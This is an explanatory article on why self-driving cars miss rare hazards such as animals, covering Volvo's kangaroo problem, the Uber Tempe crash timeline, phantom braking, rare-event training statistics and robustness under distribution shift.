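A neural network that estimates an occupancy grid from camera images also depends on its training, so it may fail on an unfamiliar shape. Wang (2025) notes in *UniOcc* that researchers often train these networks on computer-generated labels that contain errors, then score the results against the same labels. A network that reproduces the errors therefore gets a good score.

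Detecting an unknown object only helps if the rest of the system responds sensibly. Knowing an object's category helps the system predict its movement, because a parked van will probably stay where it is and a deer may not. Without a category, the system has to rely on the object's measured movement or assume the worst. Uber's software instead assumed that unknown objects would stay still.

### Volvo and the kangaroos

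Volvo's Large Animal Detection was an early attempt to make cars brake for animals. Its camera software compared an animal's shape with known examples. The World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* (2017) explains that Volvo designed the system with moose in mind. The company had been testing cars at the Tidbinbilla Nature Reserve near Canberra since late 2015, according to Just Auto's *Saving Skippy*, and by 2017 it was publicly acknowledging that kangaroos were a problem.

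Volvo's system had difficulty recognising kangaroos because their shape changes so much during a hop. Hopping also distorted its distance estimates. The Truth About Cars' *Defiant Kangaroos Stand Firmly in Path of Soulless, Self-Driving Future* (2017) reports that, according to Volvo Australia's technical manager, David Pickett, a kangaroo appeared further away in mid-air and closer again when it landed.

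The reason is that the system used the ground as a reference. On a flat road, an animal standing further away appears higher up in the camera image, so software can estimate its distance D from the position of its feet. If the camera is at height h and the feet are actually at height z above the road, the estimate becomes:

estimated distance = D × h/(h − z)

If a camera is 1.4 m above the road and a kangaroo 40 m away has its feet 0.5 m off the ground, a system that assumes the feet are on the ground will estimate the distance as 62 m. When the kangaroo lands about a third of a second later, the estimate drops to 40 m, as though the animal had moved towards the car at 250 km/h. Tracking software may reject this sudden change as an error or treat the readings as two different animals.

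Volvo's system had radar, which measures distance without using the ground. According to The Truth About Cars, the radar measured the distance, while GrabCAD's *Kangaroos and self driving cars* (2017) describes a camera and radar working together, with the ground helping to determine how far away the animal is. The trouble Pickett described suggests that a correct radar reading was not enough to override a bad estimate from the camera. GrabCAD also notes Volvo's warning that the function doesn't work when part of the animal is hidden, as it often is when an animal first comes out of a hedge.

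Volvo had already sent a team to film kangaroos beside Australian roads and was collecting data for a kangaroo detection system. It said it would deal with the problem by 2020, according to VASA's *Kangaroo Confusion Blights Self-Driving Cars*. That plan isn't evidence that Volvo's cars now brake reliably for kangaroos, and the story is too old to show how current systems perform, especially those that measure an animal's position with lidar.

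### How sure the system has to be

Suppose the software estimates a probability p that there is a real hazard ahead. Braking for nothing has a cost, C_false, which includes alarming the passengers and sometimes being hit from behind. Failing to brake for a real hazard costs C_miss. If the car brakes, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, assuming that braking prevents the collision. If it doesn't brake, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Braking is the better choice when:

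p > C_false/(C_false + C_miss)

If failing to brake for a real animal is 99 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the probability that an animal is ahead is above 1%. If it is only twice as bad, as it might be for a squirrel when a lorry is close behind, the car should brake only when that probability is above 33%.

A miss by automatic emergency braking does less harm on average than a miss by a driverless car, because the human driver will often brake anyway, so developers can set a higher threshold for it. The threshold can also be lower for a gentle response than for an emergency stop, because slowing slightly for an unclear shape on the verge does little harm if it turns out to be a bush.

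Even a threshold of 1% is hard to reach, because dangerous animals are rare. Suppose a system checks the road ten times a second and wrongly reports an animal in only one check in 100,000. It would give one false alarm every 10,000 seconds, or about every 280 km at 100 km/h. If a dangerous animal appears once in 3 million km, roughly the rate of insured animal collisions in the US, the system produces more than ten thousand false alarms for each real one, even if it detects every animal. After a single alarm, p is about 0.01%, so full braking makes sense only if a miss is more than ten thousand times as bad as a false alarm.

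The real ratio of false alarms to animals must be lower, because animals run out more often than cars hit them. But even if they run out ten times as often as they are hit, the system still raises a thousand false alarms for each animal. The error rate used here is illustrative and far too high for a car that anyone would buy. At that speed, a car driven 20,000 km a year would brake unnecessarily about 72 times a year.

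Developers can reduce false alarms by waiting for several frames to agree. Errors in different frames are not independent, because a shadow that looks like a deer in one frame will probably look like one in the next. If they were independent, requiring three frames in a row would almost eliminate false alarms. Suppose instead that a false detection has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving each further frame. Requiring three frames then cuts false alarms to one every 28,000 km, or roughly a hundred for each dangerous animal, and p rises to almost 1%.

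The wait lasts 0.2 s, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 m. If a deer is standing 70 m away, a car that would have stopped 8 m short of it now stops about 2 m short. The delay can be longer if the system recognises the deer in two frames but loses it in the third, because it may then start counting again. Checking a camera detection against radar or lidar takes less time, provided the same conditions don't mislead both sensors.

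### Phantom braking

Phantom braking is when a car slows for a hazard that isn't there. In February 2022 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into nearly 695,000 Teslas after about 300 complaints that the cars had suddenly slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) at highway speed with nothing in front of them. According to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026), reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in 2026 before NHTSA closed the case. The regulator credited Tesla's software updates and judged the remaining risk low.

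These events came from cruise control and driver assistance, not from automatic emergency braking. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) reports that complaints increased after Tesla stopped using radar, which fits the idea that a second type of sensor filters out false alarms. But complaints also increased after Tesla announced a recall for phantom braking, so publicity probably accounts for some of the rise.

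Honda's problem did involve automatic emergency braking. Daily Hornet's *93 Injuries Linked to Honda CR-V and Accord Phantom Braking* describes a 2024 federal investigation of about 3 million cars, with 2,876 complaints, 47 crashes and 93 people injured. That is about one complaint for every thousand cars. Most owners presumably don't report false alarms to the regulator, so the true number is higher by an unknown amount.

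False alarms can also have simpler causes than a poorly chosen threshold. In November 2026 the truck maker Paccar was recalling more than 6,000 trucks because their software failed to save the radar's position, according to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*. The software then used a position too far to the left, so the truck could brake for objects in the next lane. Paccar had received eight reports and estimated that 0.1% of the recalled trucks had the fault. Land Line also describes an earlier investigation of Freightliner and Western Star trucks, where reports of false braking included 24 crashes and one death.

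Complaint figures cover unnecessary braking but not failures to brake, because owners won't notice that the braking threshold is too high unless an animal runs out, and for most of them that never happens. A company can therefore reduce complaints by making the car less sensitive, so a drop in complaints alone doesn't show that detection has improved. In its release notes for version 14.3, reproduced by TeslaMagz, Tesla claims better handling of small animals through training on harder examples, but it gives no rate for unnecessary braking or failures to brake.

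American carmakers and their regulator are arguing over the same trade-off. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* describes a 2024 federal standard that requires new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and to brake automatically for pedestrians at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). At higher speeds, the car has to start braking when the hazard is further away and the evidence is weaker.

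The carmakers' trade group says NHTSA's automatic emergency braking rule would make cars brake unpredictably, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. In November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline from 2029 to 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited test results showing trouble at high speed and in low light.

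### The Tempe collision, second by second

Uber's test car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own sensors and driving software. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car was travelling at about 72 km/h on a road with street lights when a woman pushing a bicycle began to cross away from a crosswalk. The table is based on the car's log, as published by the NTSB.

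| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classified as | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | unknown object | stays still | none |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | vehicle | stays still | none |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | vehicle | along the next lane | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | switches between vehicle and unknown object | switches between staying still and the next lane | none |
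| 2.6 | 72 km/h | bicycle | stays still | none |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | bicycle | along the next lane | none |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | unknown object | stays still, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | bicycle | in the car's lane | recognises an emergency, holds back braking for 1 s |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounds an alert, plans to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | | | operator takes the wheel |

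The car had slowed slightly before the emergency for a right turn it had already planned. The operator had been looking down, with a television show streaming on her phone, until about a second before the impact. She braked 0.7 s after the impact.

The perception software failed to recognise a person pushing a bicycle. It changed its classification repeatedly and never settled on "pedestrian". But the sensors had found a solid object in the road, and the car was still 74 m away 3.9 s before impact. Braking at 3 m/s², less than half the maximum that Uber allowed, would have stopped it in about 67 m.

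The wrong label became so dangerous because Uber's engineers had designed the prediction stage to discard an object's tracking history whenever its classification changed. The software then predicted the object's path from the new category alone. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay still. The woman walked steadily across the road, but the software kept discarding the earlier positions that showed her movement. A deer that the system labelled first as a bicycle and then as an unknown object would have caused the same problem.

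The NTSB attributes the software's failure to classify her as a pedestrian to a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It also notes that the software could predict a crossing path for someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, so a correct and stable label might have been enough for it to predict hers.

Uber was worried about false alarms, so it designed the software to wait one second before emergency braking, while the system checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to act. That is five times as long as two more frames would take at ten frames a second. The car travelled about 19 m during the delay and did not warn the operator when it began.

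When the software recognised the emergency, about 22 m remained. Uber had limited braking to 7 m/s², so the car would have needed about 27 m to stop from that speed. Braking at that rate immediately would have cut the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 28 km/h. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second, so the car would have taken 1.4 s to reach the maximum. And if the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, Uber did not allow the software to brake hard to make the collision less severe.

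Uber's engineers had also set Volvo's automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever their own system was driving. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17, because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way, and hit her at under 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably optimistic.

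Uber later removed the one-second delay, kept the tracking history when a classification changed, and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. It also let braking increase faster, by up to 20 m/s² per second, and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Uber told investigators that these changes had not increased false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h). In the rerun of the sensor data from the crash, the new software braked more than 4 s before impact. This shows that the car had enough information to stop, but the engineers who wrote the software already knew what had gone wrong, so the result is weak evidence of how the car would have handled a different surprise.

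## Why do rare events stay missing after billions of miles of training?

Uber's engineers could correct the faults behind the Tempe collision because they had a recording of it. Developers have few or no recordings of many of the ways an animal can end up in front of a car, even after their cars have driven billions of miles. Some events are in the data but are so rare that a network learns little from them, and others have never happened in front of the cameras. More miles help in both cases, but much more slowly than the total mileage suggests.

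*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) searched 6.39 million miles of Waymo's driving logs for rare and difficult situations. Automatic filters picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept only 30% of what the filters found. That leaves roughly 2,000 miles, or 0.03% of the driving, and animals account for only part of it, alongside situations such as confusing roadworks and cyclists losing control.

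Mileage is a poor measure of what a network could have learned. A commuter with a 20-mile drive to work adds about 10,000 miles a year to a fleet's total, nearly all of them on the same 20 miles of road.

In a large enough fleet, however, deer collisions are not rare. At the average US rate, 10 billion miles of driving would include about 4,800 insured animal collisions, roughly 3,100 of them with deer. An animal that cars hit a thousand times less often than deer would appear in about three collisions, and one hit ten thousand times less often would probably not appear at all.

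### The curse of rarity

Even events that a fleet has recorded can have almost no effect on training. Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are, averaged over many examples. Suppose a developer trains a network on a million frames, ten of which contain an animal, and at some point in training it handles ordinary frames well but misses every animal.

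| Type of frame | Number | Loss per frame | Share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 999,990 | 0.01 | 99.5% |
| Contains an animal | 10 | 5 | 0.5% |

The network's loss is 500 times as high on the animal frames, but those frames account for only 0.5% of the total loss. Learning to detect all ten animals perfectly would lower the average loss by the same amount as reducing the loss on ordinary frames from 0.01 to 0.00995, which would not improve the detection of animals.

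Learning from the ten frames is also erratic. Developers usually adjust the network after each small random batch of frames, rather than after the whole data set. A batch of 1,000 frames has about a 1% chance of containing an animal, so about 99 adjustments in 100 carry no information about animals. In the remaining one, a single animal frame makes up a third of the batch's loss and shifts the network sharply towards detecting that animal in that picture. The next 99 adjustments may partly undo the change.

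Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, call this the curse of rarity and prove a result about its size. It concerns the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment that would reduce the loss fastest, and which developers estimate from each batch. Liu and Feng assume that the contributions of ordinary frames cancel out on average, so that only the rare frames push the network in a consistent direction. Setting the ordinary frames' contributions to zero would then give the same gradient on average, but with less noise. If rare frames make up a fraction ρ of the data:

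variance using all frames ≥ (1/ρ) × variance using only the rare frames' contributions

If ten frames in a million show an animal, the proportion of animal frames, ρ, is 0.00001. Including the ordinary frames then makes the variance of the estimate at least 100,000 times as large, so a developer would need at least 100,000 times as many frames to get the same precision.

This figure also depends on the assumption that a typical ordinary frame produces as large a gradient as a rare one. Liu and Feng argue that this is roughly true at the start of training, when the network's adjustable numbers are random. Once the network handles ordinary frames well, those frames probably add much less noise and the ratio should be far smaller, although most batches still won't contain an animal.

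Developers have standard methods for data in which some categories greatly outnumber others. According to Liu and Feng, these methods usually work for ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, but the ratio of ordinary to safety-critical events in driving often exceeds a million to 1. The problem gets harder as a driving system improves, because the system gets into fewer dangerous situations that it could learn from.

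Liu and Feng also argue that the curse of rarity doesn't depend on a long tail of different rare events. A network would have trouble learning from ten deer in a million frames even if deer were the only rare event. The length of the tail matters for events that have not happened yet.

### Estimating what has not been seen

A developer can estimate how often cars will meet something that is missing from the data, without knowing what it is. Divide events into types, such as a loose horse or an emu in the road, and suppose that type i happens at random at a rate of r_i per mile. The chance that it hasn't happened in N miles is exp(−r_i N). The expected rate of events of unseen types is therefore:

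unseen rate = Σ r_i exp(−r_i N)

Nobody can calculate this directly, because nobody knows the rates, least of all for events that no car has recorded. The statistician I. J. Good published a way round this in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's. The expected number of types that appear exactly once in N miles is Σ r_i N exp(−r_i N), which is N times the unseen rate. This gives the Good-Turing estimate:

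unseen rate ≈ (number of types seen exactly once)/N

For example, if a log of 100 million miles contains 60 types of animal and object in the road, 30 of which appear only once, the estimated rate of encounters with new types is 30 per 100 million miles, or one every 3.3 million miles. Few people drive that far in a lifetime, but a fleet that covers 29 million miles a day would have about nine such encounters daily.

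The unseen rate falls more slowly when the tail is heavier. If the i-th most common type occurs at a rate proportional to i^(−s), a smaller s means a heavier tail. After N miles, the missing types are mostly those that happen less than once in N miles. Their rates add up to an unseen rate proportional to N^(−(1 − 1/s)).

| Exponent s | Unseen rate shrinks as | Miles needed to halve it | Miles needed to cut it to a tenth |
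|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | N^(−1/6) | 64 times as many | 1,000,000 times as many |
| 1.5 | N^(−1/3) | 8 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
| 2 | N^(−1/2) | 4 times as many | 100 times as many |
| 3 | N^(−2/3) | 2.8 times as many | 32 times as many |

The true exponent s for driving is unknown. A company with a good log could estimate it from the share of recorded types that appear only once. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) shows that this share approaches 1/s as the log grows. In the imaginary log the share is one half, so s is about 2. By the paper's formulas, another 100 million miles would add about 25 new types to the original 60.

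The company would first have to decide what counts as a type of event. A network that detects deer in daylight may miss them in fog, so perhaps a deer in fog should be a separate type. Dividing events more finely usually produces more types that appear only once, and therefore a higher unseen rate. The formulas also assume that the logged miles are a random sample of the driving the system will do later, so a log from Phoenix can't be used to estimate how often a car in Maine will meet a moose.

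The estimate can fail even with a random sample. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) shows that no method can estimate the unseen rate to within a given percentage for every possible set of event rates. But Good-Turing works well for heavy tails like those in the table, which are the cases that should worry a developer most.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea to decide when to stop testing. Their method gives an upper limit on the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure. The developer can check the limit after every test and stop once it is low enough. A failure can count as new if the existing fixes wouldn't prevent it, so the developer doesn't need a fixed list of failure types. The limit has to come from the test results because, however many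 tests the developer plans in advance, the tail could be heavy enough to leave most failures undiscovered. The researchers tried the method on records of AI coding agents, not on cars.

The cost of searching for more rare events may be the main obstacle for car makers. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if hazards have a heavy tail, meaning a great many kinds that are each rare, a company might not be able to afford to find enough of the unknown ones, even if all the evidence about the known ones is good.

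### Learning by copying human drivers

Developers train many driving networks by imitation, adjusting each network until it does what human drivers did in the same situations. This way, they don't have to specify the right action for every scene. But careful drivers have few emergencies, and recordings of their driving contain even fewer in which the driver made a mistake and recovered well. *RAP* (2025) lists this lack of recoveries and failures on rare events as weaknesses of networks trained by imitation.

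The lack of recoveries matters because a network's errors affect which situations it encounters next. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how small errors lead a network into situations that the human rarely or never reached. The network has little data for those situations, so it makes larger errors and moves still further from anything in the recordings.

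In the earlier example, a driver travelling at 100 km/h responds in 0.5 s to a deer 70 m away and has slowed to 68 km/h by the time the deer is 30 m away. If a network trained on recordings of drivers like this responds half a second later, its car is still doing 86 km/h at that distance and can no longer stop in time. Steering might work better, but the recordings don't show what to do at 86 km/h with a deer 30 m ahead, because none of the human drivers got into that position.

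Developers have partial remedies. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes how PilotNet, an early network from the chip maker NVIDIA, learned from camera images that engineers had shifted and rotated to look as if the car had drifted. Another method, DART, disturbs the expert's driving during recording so that the data include corrections. In *SimScale*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated such deviations and found that adding them to real recordings made three types of driving network more robust. Shifted images can teach a network to steer back into its lane, but not how to respond to a deer it detected too late.

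A network can also copy the right action for the wrong reason, which researchers call causal confusion. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the standard example, in which the camera images include a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts for many frames, so the light predicts very well whether the driver will be braking in the next one. A network that relied on the light would match most of the braking in the recordings. On the road, it would keep braking once it had started, but it would never start braking for a deer.

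Removing the light doesn't solve the problem, because the car's recent speed gives much the same clue. A car that is slowing down will usually keep slowing down a moment later. Xu and colleagues note that a method that only extends the car's past motion can score well on nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, without camera images. A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a network responds to what is in the road.

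*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for causal confusion more directly. It removed objects one at a time from the input of SparseDrive, a research network that plans a car's path, and measured how far the planned path moved. Objects that could physically affect the car had 9.5 times as much influence on average as objects that could not. But in some frames, removing an irrelevant object moved the path as far as removing a real hazard did. Removing the influence of these irrelevant objects changed the standard error scores by less than 0.1 m, so those scores would not have revealed the problem.

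Guo and colleagues judged relevance mainly by whether an object was in the car's path or moving towards it. By that rule, a deer standing still on the verge is irrelevant, and a network that slowed down for it would appear confused. A careful driver would slow down too, so some of what counts as a fault in the test could be useful caution.

Training can discourage these shortcuts. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) cites ChauffeurNet, an earlier driving network whose developers randomly hid the car's past motion during training so that the network could not depend on it. But *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) calls shortcut learning an open challenge for end-to-end driving. It also discusses driving systems built on vision-language models, which process images and text. When these systems score better, it is unclear whether they have learned cause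 and effect or found new shortcuts in the language.

### Are 10 billion miles enough?

CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) quotes a January 2026 post in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that "roughly 10 billion miles of training data is needed" for safe unsupervised driving. He added that "reality has a super long tail of complexity". According to Teslarati, he was replying to a post about the gap between demonstrations and finished products. He gave no calculation for the figure, and Electrek reports that he had previously suggested 6 billion miles.

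Tesla's total for Full Self-Driving (Supervised) reached 10.03 billion miles in May 2026, including more than 3.7 billion in cities. Carscoops put the growth at about 29 million miles a day, which would bring the total to around 17 billion by the end of the year. Most of these miles are recent. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026) reports that annual mileage rose from 6 million in 2021 to 4.25 billion in 2025.

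The billions of miles are those driven with the system switched on, not miles of training data. A quiet motorway trip adds to the total even if Tesla never trains on it, and Tesla can also train on trips driven entirely by a person.

If event rates follow a power law like those in the table, the unseen rate falls smoothly, with no sudden change at 10 billion miles. Going from 6 billion to 10 billion miles lowers it by 16% if the exponent is 1.5 and by 23% if it is 2. After that, it falls more and more slowly. The unseen rate measures only how often the car meets something new, and a car that brakes for any solid object in its path may handle many new things well.

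When Tesla passed Musk's mark of 10 billion miles, its customers still had to supervise the system. Tesla was running some robotaxis without supervision, and it put their total at 1 million miles as of early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). In December the company claimed 10 million autonomous miles for its robotaxis, but it was unclear whether that included supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Waymo's cars had driven over 200 million miles autonomously by then, about 2% of Musk's figure. A company can evidently run driverless cars with far fewer than 10 billion miles of road driving, at least in defined areas and with lidar and radar as well as cameras. These mileage totals don't show how safely the cars handle rare events.

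### Searching for rare events and giving them more weight

Developers can search a fleet's recordings for unusual moments and train mostly on those. Tesla has described a "shadow mode", which compares what the human driver does with what the software would have done and picks out the differences. A driver who brakes hard for a wallaby that the software ignored would produce a useful recording, but if neither reacts, there is no difference to pick out. Liu and Feng point out that the research literature contains no details of how shadow mode works, so outsiders can't judge how much it finds.

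Waymo has published much more about its search. Its filters sort events into 11 categories using labels that its software produces automatically, such as the positions and predicted paths of objects. Engineers also use Google's Gemini model to look for particular rare objects, and people then review the results. Animals fall under "foreign object debris", together with furniture, broken glass and flooded roads. The public data set contains 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each. (Waymo gives the total as about 12 hours, although that many clips would last about 22.) The filters can miss animals that the labelling software fails to detect, which are the ones a developer most needs to find, although the Gemini search may catch some of them.

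To test networks on the clips, Waymo asked trained raters to score three possible paths for the car in each scene from 0 to 10. A network gets a high score if its planned path is close to one the raters liked, and the lowest possible score is 4. Waymo's basic model scored 7.14 before training on the rare clips and 7.22 after. Adding more cameras raised this to 7.30, and having the model generate several answers raised it to 7.39.

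The gain from the rare clips is small, and it isn't independent evidence that they help, because Waymo assumed that a network trained on them should score higher and ran the comparison to check its scoring method. Other teams scored higher on the public test. The team with the best reported result, 7.986, also used other driving data and rewarded its network during training for scoring well on this measure, so its result doesn't show how much the rare clips contributed. In all these tests the network only proposes a path, so they don't show what would have happened if the car had followed it.

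Searches also tend to find the more common kinds of rare event. *nuReasoning* (2026) describes 20,000 clips chosen by software and then checked by experts. A large share of them show roadworks. About 81.3% of the clips are in the lowest qualifying band of the difficulty scale, where the car has to slow down or give way but nothing nearly hits it. Only 0.4%, or about 80 clips, are in the highest band. A deer jumping out at close range would belong near the top of the scale, where there are few examples. No search can find an event that hasn't happened to any car in the fleet.

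Once developers have found rare examples, they can give them more weight in training. If each of the ten animal frames in the million counted 1,000 times, the animals would account for 83% of the total loss instead of 0.5%. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019) tried a related method, adjusting the network using only the examples with the largest errors in each batch. The network became significantly better at handling rare events but somewhat worse at ordinary driving.

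In earlier work, Liu and Feng trained simulated traffic to challenge a self-driving car, and found that using only safety-critical moments greatly reduced the noise in training. In a 2022 preprint, they argue that crashes alone would be the wrong examples for training the car itself. The network also needs near misses in which the car avoided a collision, so that training can reward what worked as well as penalise what didn't.

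Extra weight can also cause false alarms. A network trained with every animal counted 1,000 times learns that animals are 1,000 times as common as they really are. If a vague shape has a 0.01% chance of being an animal, the network would put the chance at about 9%. A car that brakes whenever the estimate exceeds 1% would then brake for thousands of shadows for every animal. Engineers can scale the estimates back down if they know how common animals really are, but weighting doesn't add variety. A network trained on ten pictures of deer, each counted 1,000 times, may learn to recognise those pictures without learning to recognise other deer.

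## Does training on rare events make a system robust?

A network trained on a thousand recordings of deer crossing roads is robust only if it also handles cases those recordings may not include, such as a deer in mid-leap, half hidden by a parked car or dark against a low sun, or an escaped ostrich. Some of what it learned will probably carry over to these cases, but the number of recordings doesn't measure how much.

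Test results can hide the difference. Average accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples from the same source as the training data. If condition i makes up a share w_i of the test, and the system is right in a share a_i of those cases, then:

average accuracy = Σ w_i a_i

Accuracy under distribution shift is the same sum computed on examples from a different source, such as another region or season, where the shares differ and some conditions may be new. Worst-case performance is the lowest a_i, however rare that condition is. The numbers in the table are invented.

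| Condition | Share of ordinary test | Share on a forest road at dusk | Accuracy before extra training | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer standing in good light | 90% | 30% | 90% | 99% |
| Deer crossing in poor light | 9% | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Deer leaping, half hidden | 1% | 30% | 20% | 20% |

The extra training raises average accuracy from 87.5% to 97.4% and accuracy on the forest road from 61% to 72%, but worst-case accuracy stays at 20%. If the developer had instead improved only accuracy on leaping, half-hidden deer, raising it to 80%, average accuracy would have risen to just 88.1%, but accuracy on the forest road would have reached 79%. A developer who chose between the two versions by average accuracy would pick the one that does worse on the forest road.

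Worst-case performance is meaningful only for a stated set of conditions. No camera can detect a deer in total darkness, so if every condition counts, the worst-case detection rate is always zero. One sensible limit is to include only conditions that an attentive human driver could handle.

### Familiar animals in unfamiliar places

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested how well networks recognize the same kinds of animal in new places. They used 57,868 pictures from camera traps, which biologists fix in one spot and which take pictures when something warm or moving passes. The pictures came from 20 sites in the American Southwest and covered 15 kinds of animal, including coyotes and bobcats. The researchers trained networks on pictures from ten sites, then tested them on pictures taken at those sites on other days and at nine new sites.

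| Task | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the animal from the whole picture (errors) | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Naming the animal from a cropped picture (errors) | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Finding the animal in a single picture (score out of 100) | about 77 | about 71 |
| Finding the animal in a short burst of pictures (score out of 100) | about 85 | about 85 |

Errors in naming the animal more than doubled at the new sites, even though the mix of species was similar. Cropping the picture around the animal removed most of the background and reduced errors, but they still more than doubled at the new sites. The background was therefore probably not the only cause. Lighting, cameras and viewing angles also varied between sites.

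More pictures from the same ten sites hardly improved accuracy at new sites. The network correctly identified 80.6% of the cropped animals at new sites when trained on a quarter of the available pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. According to the paper's trend lines, a network needed 10,000 training pictures of a species to do as well at new sites as it did with 500 at familiar ones. Results for individual species varied widely around those lines, so the factor of 20 is rough.

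Detecting animals transferred to new sites much better than identifying their species. This is useful for cars, which can often brake for an animal without knowing what species it is. But the near-perfect transfer in the last row depended on bursts of up to five pictures taken about a second apart, which is too slow for a car at 100 km/h. A car's cameras take pictures much faster, but a deer hidden by a bush is usually still hidden a tenth of a second later. The detectors also produced far too many false alarms for use in a car. When they were set to find 95% of the animals, about 99 in 100 detections were wrong.

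Beery and colleagues also tried a commercial recognition service on photographs of cows. It labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture correctly but did not detect one on a beach. A network that has learned mostly from deer in woods and fields could similarly miss a deer on asphalt.

In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (2019), Beery, Morris and Yang suggested splitting the task as a remedy. A general detector, trained on animals from many places, first finds the animal, and a second network then learns the local species from a smaller set of labelled pictures. Researchers still use the 2018 pictures to test for this kind of shift, and *WildIng* (2026) combines them with pictures from the Serengeti.

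### Familiar objects in strange positions

A network can also fail when an object is familiar but its position is unusual. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, made computer models of 30 objects relevant to traffic, including a school bus and a fire truck, and tested a widely used image network on them. The network named the objects correctly in 83% of ordinary views. When the researchers moved and turned each object at random, it was right in only about 3% of views for the typical object. Tilting a correctly named object by as little as 8 degrees could make the network misidentify it.

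They then added odd positions of 30 object models to the training data of another network. Its error rate on new random positions of the same objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects of the same kinds it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The extra training made the network much better at recognising the objects it had trained on, but only slightly more robust to odd positions of other objects.

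The 3% figure greatly overstates how often such a network would fail on the road, because cars rarely meet a school bus upside down. But animals may be harder to recognize than buses, because a bus keeps its shape when it turns, while a running deer's outline changes with every stride. Changing shape was also part of the difficulty Volvo had with hopping kangaroos.

### Have larger models caught up with people?

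The networks in those two studies are old and small by current standards. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with larger networks, vision-language models and 24 people. Each chose between two names for an object, so guessing scores 50%. Half the people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150. Flickering noise followed each picture to interrupt the brain's processing. All 24 people later repeated the test without a time limit.

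| Viewer | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The best of the five vision networks was trained on 3.6 billion pictures and still scored only 70.1% on rotated objects, so a huge training set was not enough by itself. Gemini almost matched the people. Both the people and the language models were given the two possible names, which may have helped them make sense of the picture, but a driving system gets no such hint.

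The researchers had chosen nearly half of the rotated pictures because another network had misidentified them, so the comparison was somewhat unfair to the networks. On the remaining rotated pictures, people were still almost always right, and the best vision network scored 82%.

People took about two seconds on average when they had no time limit, and when an animal suddenly enters the road, a driver may have no more than that to see it and stop. The experiment used still pictures of objects on a plain background. The 150 ms result probably underestimates drivers, though, since a deer usually stays in view and its movement gives extra clues.

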